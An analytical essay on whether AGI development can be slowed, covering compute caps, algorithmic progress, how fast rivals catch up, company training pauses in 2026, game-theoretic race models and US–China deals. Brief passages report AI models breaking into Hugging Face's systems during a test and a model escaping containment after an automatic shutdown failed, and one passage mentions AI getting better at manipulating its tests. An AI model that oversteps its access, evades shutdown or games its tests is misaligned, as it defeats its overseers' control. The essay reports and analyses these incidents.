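Researchers took a small modern transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the changes developers had made over the years each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers displaced, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for other improvements, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

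The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added another 3.7-fold, again mostly for large runs. With smaller improvements included, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and the better balance of model size and data made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

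If this is right, large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones. For very small runs, the researchers estimate that algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, less than chips did. The overall rate of algorithmic progress would also be harder to measure, because it depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger models that use one technique appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but has only a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

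*Algorithmic progress in language models*, however, had found the same effect negligible in its data on past systems. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which are better suited to isolating a cause, but none of their models had more than 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way. They also didn't cover innovations after 2023.

Their result is also less reassuring about sixteen chips than it first appears. They used a 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 operations, and sixteen H100s perform about fifteen times that in a year, so the two big changes they identified would already work well for the small team. The team would miss out only on methods that start to pay off in still larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a technique that saves almost nothing in a run of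 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If most future progress is like that, the times in the table are too short, perhaps by a lot.

### Experiments, data and the cost of running an AI

Discovering the better methods also takes compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli discusses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If this formula held exactly, a team with as much labour as a leading laboratory but a thousandth of its compute would make progress about 22 times more slowly. The exponents are guesses that nobody has tested over such a range, but it seems implausible that sixteen chips alone could produce sixfold gains every year.

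A small team would therefore depend on what larger developers reveal. In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that the time left before AGI was a common resource and that researchers used it up by publishing. He thought they used up more of it with each step from an unpublished result to a paper, then to released code and then to a released model. If the laboratories stopped publishing, the cost of a given capability would fall more slowly for outsiders, though leaks and theft would still help them.

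Much of the progress may come from data rather than algorithms. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared the model designs and training texts of 2019 with those of 2025 in small-scale tests. Read crudely, their result suggests that better text accounted for most of the improvement. In 2019 a typical collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 collections were far larger, and their makers had trained classifiers to pick out the text that improves a model most. Some of the best collections are free to download, which helps a small team as much as a large one, but outsiders could use a laboratory's private data only if they stole it.

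AI may speed up the search for better methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because he expects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is closer, the rates in the table could rise even without larger budgets. If Tadepalli is closer, limiting developers' compute for experiments would slow them considerably.

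A small team that built an AGI would have little hardware to run it on. With sixteen chips, it could run only a few copies at once, while a company with 100,000 could run a great many. The first AGI might therefore be less dangerous if it came from a small team than from a large company. This would not have reassured Yudkowsky much, because he imagined a system that grows more powerful as somebody adds computing resources, and an AGI or its owner could try to rent or steal more.

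### How quickly a compute cap decays

An international limit on training runs would have to fall over time to keep restraining the same capability. A cap of 10^26 operations would need to drop to 10^25 within about 1.3 years if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 2.1 years if it improves threefold. National laws that use such thresholds face the same problem. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, which would offset about 1.3 to 2.1 years of progress at those rates.

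Some advocates of an agreement had hoped for more time. BackslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for proposals that depend on monitoring compute, such as Plan A, which would let developers publish their algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. Another reader added that secret projects now looked easier than the plan's designers had assumed. Nesov was less alarmed because he thought the more dangerous capabilities might still need large training runs. He estimated that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 would take about 10^26 operations, even with methods the company had found since training it.

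A cap might also stay effective for longer by slowing the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms. They point out that researchers can easily overlook a method that works only at large scale, because it seems unimpressive in small tests. If nobody is allowed to run large tests, some of those methods will stay undiscovered. So under a worldwide cap, the lower rows of the table may be a better guide than the top one, though an agreement that left small experiments alone would still allow some progress.

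Yudkowsky was therefore right that a limit on compute cannot hold AGI back forever, but he seems to have underestimated how long it could delay it. If training AGI would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, it would be six to twenty-four years before sixteen chips could train it, compared with the three months to two years that he allowed. Even six years would be useful to alignment researchers. But to get the full benefit, states would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered clusters of a few dozen chips, and inspectors would have to find machines that fit in an office.

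## Whether the leading companies could hold back and how fast rivals catch up

If the first AGI is likely to come from one of a few large companies, those companies could delay it by declining to build it. Yudkowsky thought some of them might, but he expected somebody else to catch up within three months to two years.

### The forecasts

In his September 2021 forecast, DeepMind reached AGI first and another developer followed a year later. DeepMind would lose that lead if a foreign government stole its code and ran it with more computing power. If the second developer was Anthropic, he could imagine it also keeping its system below a dangerous level, but he did not see how the world could survive once the technology spread further.

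In his June 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI predicted that five others would catch up with the leader after two years. Even if somebody stopped Facebook's lab, he wrote, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

The short end of his range, three months, was for a leader who began keeping secrets only once AGI was plainly close, when almost everything a rival needed would already be published. He cared about the gap because, even after a breakthrough in alignment, the leader would need time to apply it to a real system before the next developer reached AGI.

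### How secrets get out

Researchers earned status and higher salaries by publishing, and Yudkowsky thought it futile to ask them all to act against their own interests. He wanted DeepMind to change the rewards so that researchers could keep a discovery to themselves and still get promoted. He also wanted them to work in small closed groups that did not share results even with the rest of the company. He expected that if 150 employees knew a secret, one would let it slip over a beer, or copy the files once a crisis began.

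He worried about theft because a single careless thief could cause disaster. In one of his scenarios, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everyone dies.

The companies did become more secretive, partly to protect their business. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had trained the model. But secrecy has not stopped rivals from catching up quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and a paper explaining the method.

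Weights have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Even without the weights, rivals can query a better model and train their own on its answers, which is called distillation. The better model's owner cannot easily prevent this while selling access to the public.

### How long rivals have taken

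Nobody has yet built an AI that could destroy the world, so estimates of how fast rivals would catch up have to rely on weaker systems. GPT-4 is a convenient example because it was clearly ahead of every other model when it came out. By March 2025, two years later, seven other companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba) had models that matched or beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests. Yudkowsky predicted that five others would catch up within two years of the first AI that could destroy the world.

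The gaps between leading developers and their rivals have stayed short. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A few months later it put the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a more recent judgement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

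These figures may slightly understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, Yudkowsky's forecast has held up well, and two years now looks like an overestimate of the leader's head start.

However, the leader could delay AGI by more than its head start if it stopped, because followers copy some of what it does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

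How long a pause by the leader would delay a dangerous capability depends on how fast the follower can advance with nobody to copy. Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader stops when it is a year away from the capability and the follower is seven months behind. If the follower can keep up the leader's old pace throughout, it reaches the capability after 19 months, seven months later than the leader would have. If it goes only half as fast once it has nobody to copy, it takes seven months to reach the point where the leader stopped and another 24 to cover the rest. It then reaches the capability after 31 months, 19 months later than the leader would have.

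It is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth. DeepSeek clearly did a lot of its own work on R1, but it knew from o1 that the approach could succeed, and finding that out often takes the most resources.

### Talking researchers out of it

In April 2022 lc, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed stopping the leading companies from inside. lc expected progress towards AGI to depend more on a few companies, such as DeepMind and Facebook's laboratory, than on cheaper chips. If so, fairly few people were doing the dangerous work, and somebody could talk to them.

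lc compared the situation to Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel does not leave Iranian scientists alone in the hope of coping with the bomb later, and lc thought that people who expected AGI to kill everyone were oddly passive by comparison. The proposal itself involved only persuasion. lc had already tried this in an online chat run by EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, and wanted to adapt the approach to DeepMind and OpenAI.

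Many readers liked the idea, and several were surprised that people hadn't discussed it more. One warned that researchers who felt attacked would dismiss the argument and every later version of it. Another argued that the researchers most worried about safety are the most likely to quit, which would leave AGI to those who worry least. That seems to me the harder problem for lc's plan.

 lc replied that a researcher's good intentions matter little if the research itself brings AGI closer. Those who became worried but kept their jobs might also push their employers towards alignment work.

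Something like that lesser outcome has since happened. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They did not offer to stop work. It is unclear how much outside persuasion contributed, since by then the signatories could see for themselves that AI was getting close to automating their jobs.

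### The promises made at Seoul

The companies had already promised to stop under some conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each company agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would define the risks it considered intolerable and publish a policy for avoiding them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below the threshold it had set.

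METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in March 2025, so many signatories of the Seoul commitments had missed the deadline for publishing one, including all the Chinese signatories. xAI's policy was only a draft. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

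It is harder to judge whether the companies have kept the promise to stop, because each one sets its own thresholds, decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It reasoned that stopping would not help while its competitors continued.

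### The stops of 2026

Six months later a leading company, OpenAI, did stop some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. In July OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during what was supposed to be an internal security test. OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

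OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the largest planned run was still on hold after some other work had resumed. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would take about 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitored. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

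The company stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to restart the model's training from scratch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reported that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

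Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

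| Stop | What the company halted | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, disclosed in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work with less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models |
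| Anthropic, 14 days after each new frontier model | Use of the new model to improve future models | The same research with older models |

### How much time a company can buy alone

These stops are evidence against the view that commercial pressure would never let a leading company pause. OpenAI held back its largest run while, according to 刘, investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and six weeks is a large part of a lead that may be only a few months. In 2021, Yudkowsky had allowed that companies might behave this way.

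Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. 刘 reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI, that laboratories might learn to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly.

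Even if the stops were wholly sincere, they probably gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The number is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late gets about 14 to 23% more out of the same compute. The late model will therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, and its competitors have kept working in the meantime.

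The 14-day wait could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that repeating it while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is no longer than that because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

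The 14-day wait falls well short of what Amodei had hoped for. His September essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85.

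Amodei has reasons for not going further. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says, though, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, which he thinks they are more likely to do if it leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that keeping that lead requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

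The leading companies could gain more time by acting together. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore proposes combining joint action by the laboratories with government measures to make coordination easier.

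By Amodei's figures, one American company can stop for a few months before another overtakes it, and all of them together can stop for perhaps six to twelve months before a Chinese company overtakes them. They would have longer if Chinese developers slowed down because they had nothing to copy. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

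## Whether rival states and companies are bound to race

Any proposal for an agreement with China meets the objection that China would go ahead anyway and win. Scott Alexander warned in a 2022 post that a slowdown would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies. As Grace summarises the argument, others would then reach AGI first, so the world's survival would depend on their competence and its future on their values. Countries might agree to slow down together, but some are "large, scary, and hard to talk to".

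People soon cited the post as a case against slowing AI. In March 2023 Alexander asked them to stop, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* that he was "not against it" and had only been explaining the state of the discussion.

The economist James Miller had made a stronger claim, which he quoted in the forum discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He argued that countries might race at full speed, even if they knew that haste could destroy the world, because the first with an obedient superintelligence could shut down its rivals' projects. He thought they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Miller imagined an American president who considers letting China and the United States monitor each other's programmes, but rejects the idea because each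 country would build a fake programme for the other to watch.

The same discussion quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI. They agreed it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

### A race that somebody always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Shulman contributed to it while a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

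In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

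Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

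The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, meaning that the largest possible lead in skill helps a team no more than dropping every precaution would.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
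| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's skill, including their own. Enmity (e) affects whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's skill or only their own. At e = 0.5, the table shows less danger when all skills are public. At e = 1 the two cases are equally dangerous, but if μ rises to 2, two teams face a 42% chance of disaster when all skills are public and 33% when each team knows only its own.

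Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers can now test one another's models as soon as they come out, so the field has probably moved towards the more dangerous public case. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of a few months does not allow much caution.

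The model cannot show that anyone has to race, though, because the teams in it have no option to stay out. They choose how careful to be, and then one of them builds the AI.

### When building pays

Grace's games of December 2022 let the players choose not to build. She starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1, and the player with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9, and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1. Building is the better choice whatever the other does, as in Miller's prisoner's dilemma.

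She then adds a chance p that everyone loses 10 if anybody builds. The payoffs become:

- **Building alone:** the builder pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1−p and loses 10 with probability p, which comes to 9−20p.
- **Both building:** each pays 1 and runs the risk, but takes nothing from the other, which comes to −1−10p.
- **Holding back while the other builds:** the player loses 10 either way, to the disaster or to the rival.
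- **Both holding back:** each gets 0.

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when 9−20p is greater than 0, which means p is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is the better choice when −1−10p is greater than −10, which means p is below 0.9. Grace works through the case p = 0.5, and these thresholds follow from the same numbers.

| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds | Both hold back | Best choice |
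|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | −1.5 | −10 | 0 | Build, whatever the other does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 | Do what the other does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | 0 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

When p is between 45% and 90%, two selfish players can both hold back without either gaining by being the first to build. But holding back is the better choice only if r, the chance that the other player builds, is below 2 − 0.9/p. A player therefore has to be at least 80% sure that the other will hold back when p is 50%, but only 20% sure when p is 75%.

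Miller was therefore wrong to think that countries which understood the danger would necessarily be in a prisoner's dilemma. If they put p high enough, they would be in a different game. But countries will still race if their leaders believe p is small, or merely think the other side believes this. A government that puts p at 60% will still build if it thinks its rival puts p at 5%, because it expects that rival to build regardless.

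Taken literally, these numbers imply that Grace herself should race, since she put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7% in the 2022 interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. But she had made up the payoffs, and she points out that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. Changing the assumptions changes the thresholds considerably.

| Assumption | Always build | Do what the other does | Always hold back |
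|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster costs 10 | p below 45% | 45% to 90% | p above 90% |
| A disaster costs 100 | p below 8.2% | 8.2% to 90% | p above 90% |
| A disaster costs 100, and a second builder adds a separate and equal chance of one | p below 8.2% | 8.2% to 8.9% | p above 8.9% |

Making the disaster worse lowers the first threshold but leaves the second at 90%, because once a rival is building, everyone faces the danger anyway, and a player who also builds at least avoids defeat. But if the second project adds its own chance of disaster, and that chance is above 8.9%, holding back is better even against a rival who is certain to build.

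A lot depends on whether joining the race makes it more dangerous. People who expect every AGI project to be about equally unsafe should think it does, but those who trust their own project more than a rival's may think joining makes everyone safer. Amodei defends staying at the frontier in roughly this way. In an essay for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Grace compared this attitude to that of a man in a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. The man knows that running may break the ice, but thinks he can run more carefully than Bob, who might run for the riches.

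Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the best policy was to put everything into safety, even though unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent put everything into speed, and the opponent was somewhat more likely to make bad use of a victory. This policy guaranteed defeat, but half of the benefit of one side's safety work reached the other side, and losing to a half-safe opponent was better than an even chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the opponent using the safety work, and Grace warns that plausible changes to the inputs can alter it.

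Companies may have more reason to race than countries do. Grace writes in Time that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. A company that wins keeps much of the profit, while any disaster falls on everyone. A government can correct this by imposing the same limits on every company in its country, but nobody can impose limits on two rival states.

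### How much the loser loses

Grace's games assume that the winner takes everything. Alexander doubted this in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Whoever won the "race" for electricity or cars did not rule the world, and every developed country now has both. He thought being two years behind in AI would usually mean having slightly worse AI, much as rivals had slightly worse planes after America invented stealth bombers. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not.

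He thought AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it began improving itself so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. In that case nobody would have time to correct its mistakes, and the winner would very probably lose control of it. So he objected to people who dismiss alignment by calling AI just another technology and then say the race is too important to leave time for alignment.

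This is a good reply to anyone who holds both views, but a government might reasonably fear a rival's AI without believing in runaway self-improvement. AI that stays under control could still give one country a temporary military advantage, for instance by breaking into its rival's computers.

Alexander also argued that who controls a successful superintelligence matters less than people think. He expected so much wealth that any ruler who was not a sadist could let everyone live well, and he thought Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met that standard. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, he was arguing that enmity (e) is low, whereas Amodei's fear of authoritarian states implies that it is much higher.

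In a December 2025 essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), Alexander concluded that AI safety had too small an effect on the race with China to matter, and that it was unclear which side it helped. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases him as saying that the United States had about ten times China's compute, that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training, and that export controls mattered far more. This is a convincing defence of safety testing, but it does not show that the United States could stop for years without losing its lead, because a long halt would set it back far more than a 2% rise in training costs.

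### What Washington and Beijing have done

American officials often describe AI as a race that the country has to win. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (2026) quotes the government's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". David Feith told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the Trump administration's policy "rightly recognizes" that America must win.

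The Trump administration's policy on chips has been much less consistent. In 2025 it reversed its restrictions on the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The administration presented the reversal as a negotiating tool, though Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, also interpreted it as an admission that China had leverage through its control of critical raw materials. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip used in many of the world's largest AI supercomputers. The former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw no sign that Trump had received anything in return.

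The administration also held back from punishing Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls, for fear of upsetting a trade truce, according to *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (CNAS, 2026). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) found in September that the licensed chips were still not reaching them. In November, shortly before Trump met Xi, the US government tightened its policy again, with new rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in overseas data centres, according to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026). Scissors and Wong complained in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington could not claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China.

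The American record fits better with a belief that AI is an extremely valuable technology in which a smaller lead is tolerable than with a belief that second place means losing everything. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the H200 decision on similar grounds. A government that thought second place meant losing everything would hardly sell its rival the means to catch up. Nor would a government behave this way if it thought AGI had an even chance of killing everyone.

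China's conduct is also hard to explain solely as a race for AGI. China began trying to make its own AI chips long before the American controls, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, so it would probably continue without them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the United States and China have such different goals for AI that their competition is hard to call a race.

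All this counts against the claim that states must race at any cost. It gives less support to hopes of restraint, because the United States was trading away part of its lead, not slowing its own developers. The chip policy looks like the policy of a government that thinks p is low, and when p is low, building is the better choice in Grace's game.

It is unclear whether export controls make the race safer. In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where teams know each other's capabilities, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Controls may widen the lead, but they may also increase enmity, and if both double, safety does not improve.

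### Deals between countries that do not trust each other

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to offer a deal that slows both countries, and to threaten to throttle China's AI development if China refuses.

The players in Grace's game are equals, so the game doesn't cover the case where one country is behind. Suppose that the country in second place would lose 3 from a freeze, because a freeze locks in the other's lead. If p is 50%, it would lose only 1 on average by building alone, so it would prefer to build. A deal could reduce its loss from a freeze, for instance by letting it catch up part of the way. A threat that added 3 to its loss from building would also be enough, since it would then lose 4 by building alone.

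A threat of this kind works only if China believes that the United States will carry it out, and will stop if China agrees. Washington loosened and tightened its chip rules several times in a year, so China has reason to doubt both. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as still undecided between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls firmly.

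China may also suspect that an agreement is meant to make it lose. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in which a counterpart in Beijing was told that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* shows distrust on the American side too, rating China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low.

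In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that distrust between the two countries will last. Wagman thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In Grace's game, this means keeping r low.

Wagman would have the two countries agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which warning signs should make them slow down, leaving aside a general speed limit for AI, censorship and military use. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, AI systems getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of compute. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified work before anyone reached that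 capability. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, so she aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that both countries are better off keeping the agreement.

If the penalties were real and large enough, such a deal could work even between leaders who do not share the pessimists' view of the danger. Suppose they put p at 20%. Building alone is then worth 5 in Grace's game, and each side is tempted to cheat. But if inspectors catch 60% of cheats and impose a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 6, which is more than a side gains by cheating.

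But a country that had built an obedient superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish, so the other side would have to discover the cheating and respond before the project was finished. That is a good reason to set the warning signs early, as Wagman proposes, but early signs are also the easiest to dispute. If AI does 60% of the research at an American company and Chinese officials call that the agreed danger level, the Americans can answer that 60% is the wrong figure, or that human researchers are still in charge.

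## Whether governments and the public could be persuaded of the danger

Governments will not agree on warning signs unless they believe in the danger. Before 2023, many of the pessimists expected to convince hardly anyone. Some also feared that convincing governments would be worse than failing to, because a frightened government might decide to build AGI before its rivals did.

Persuading someone to support restraint means getting them to agree that AI might kill everyone, then to rank that danger above most other problems, and then to give something up to reduce it, such as profits or a lead over China. People can stop after the first or second step.

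### Why the pessimists expected to fail

Byrnes thought regulation to slow AGI research would fail because nearly everyone, from voters to lobbyists, likes research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. In the passage Grace quotes, he added that trying to pass such regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason in 2017, when he argued that "there's no fire alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that the fear of looking foolish holds people back, and that a fire alarm gets them out because, once it rings,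 everybody knows that nobody will laugh at them for leaving.

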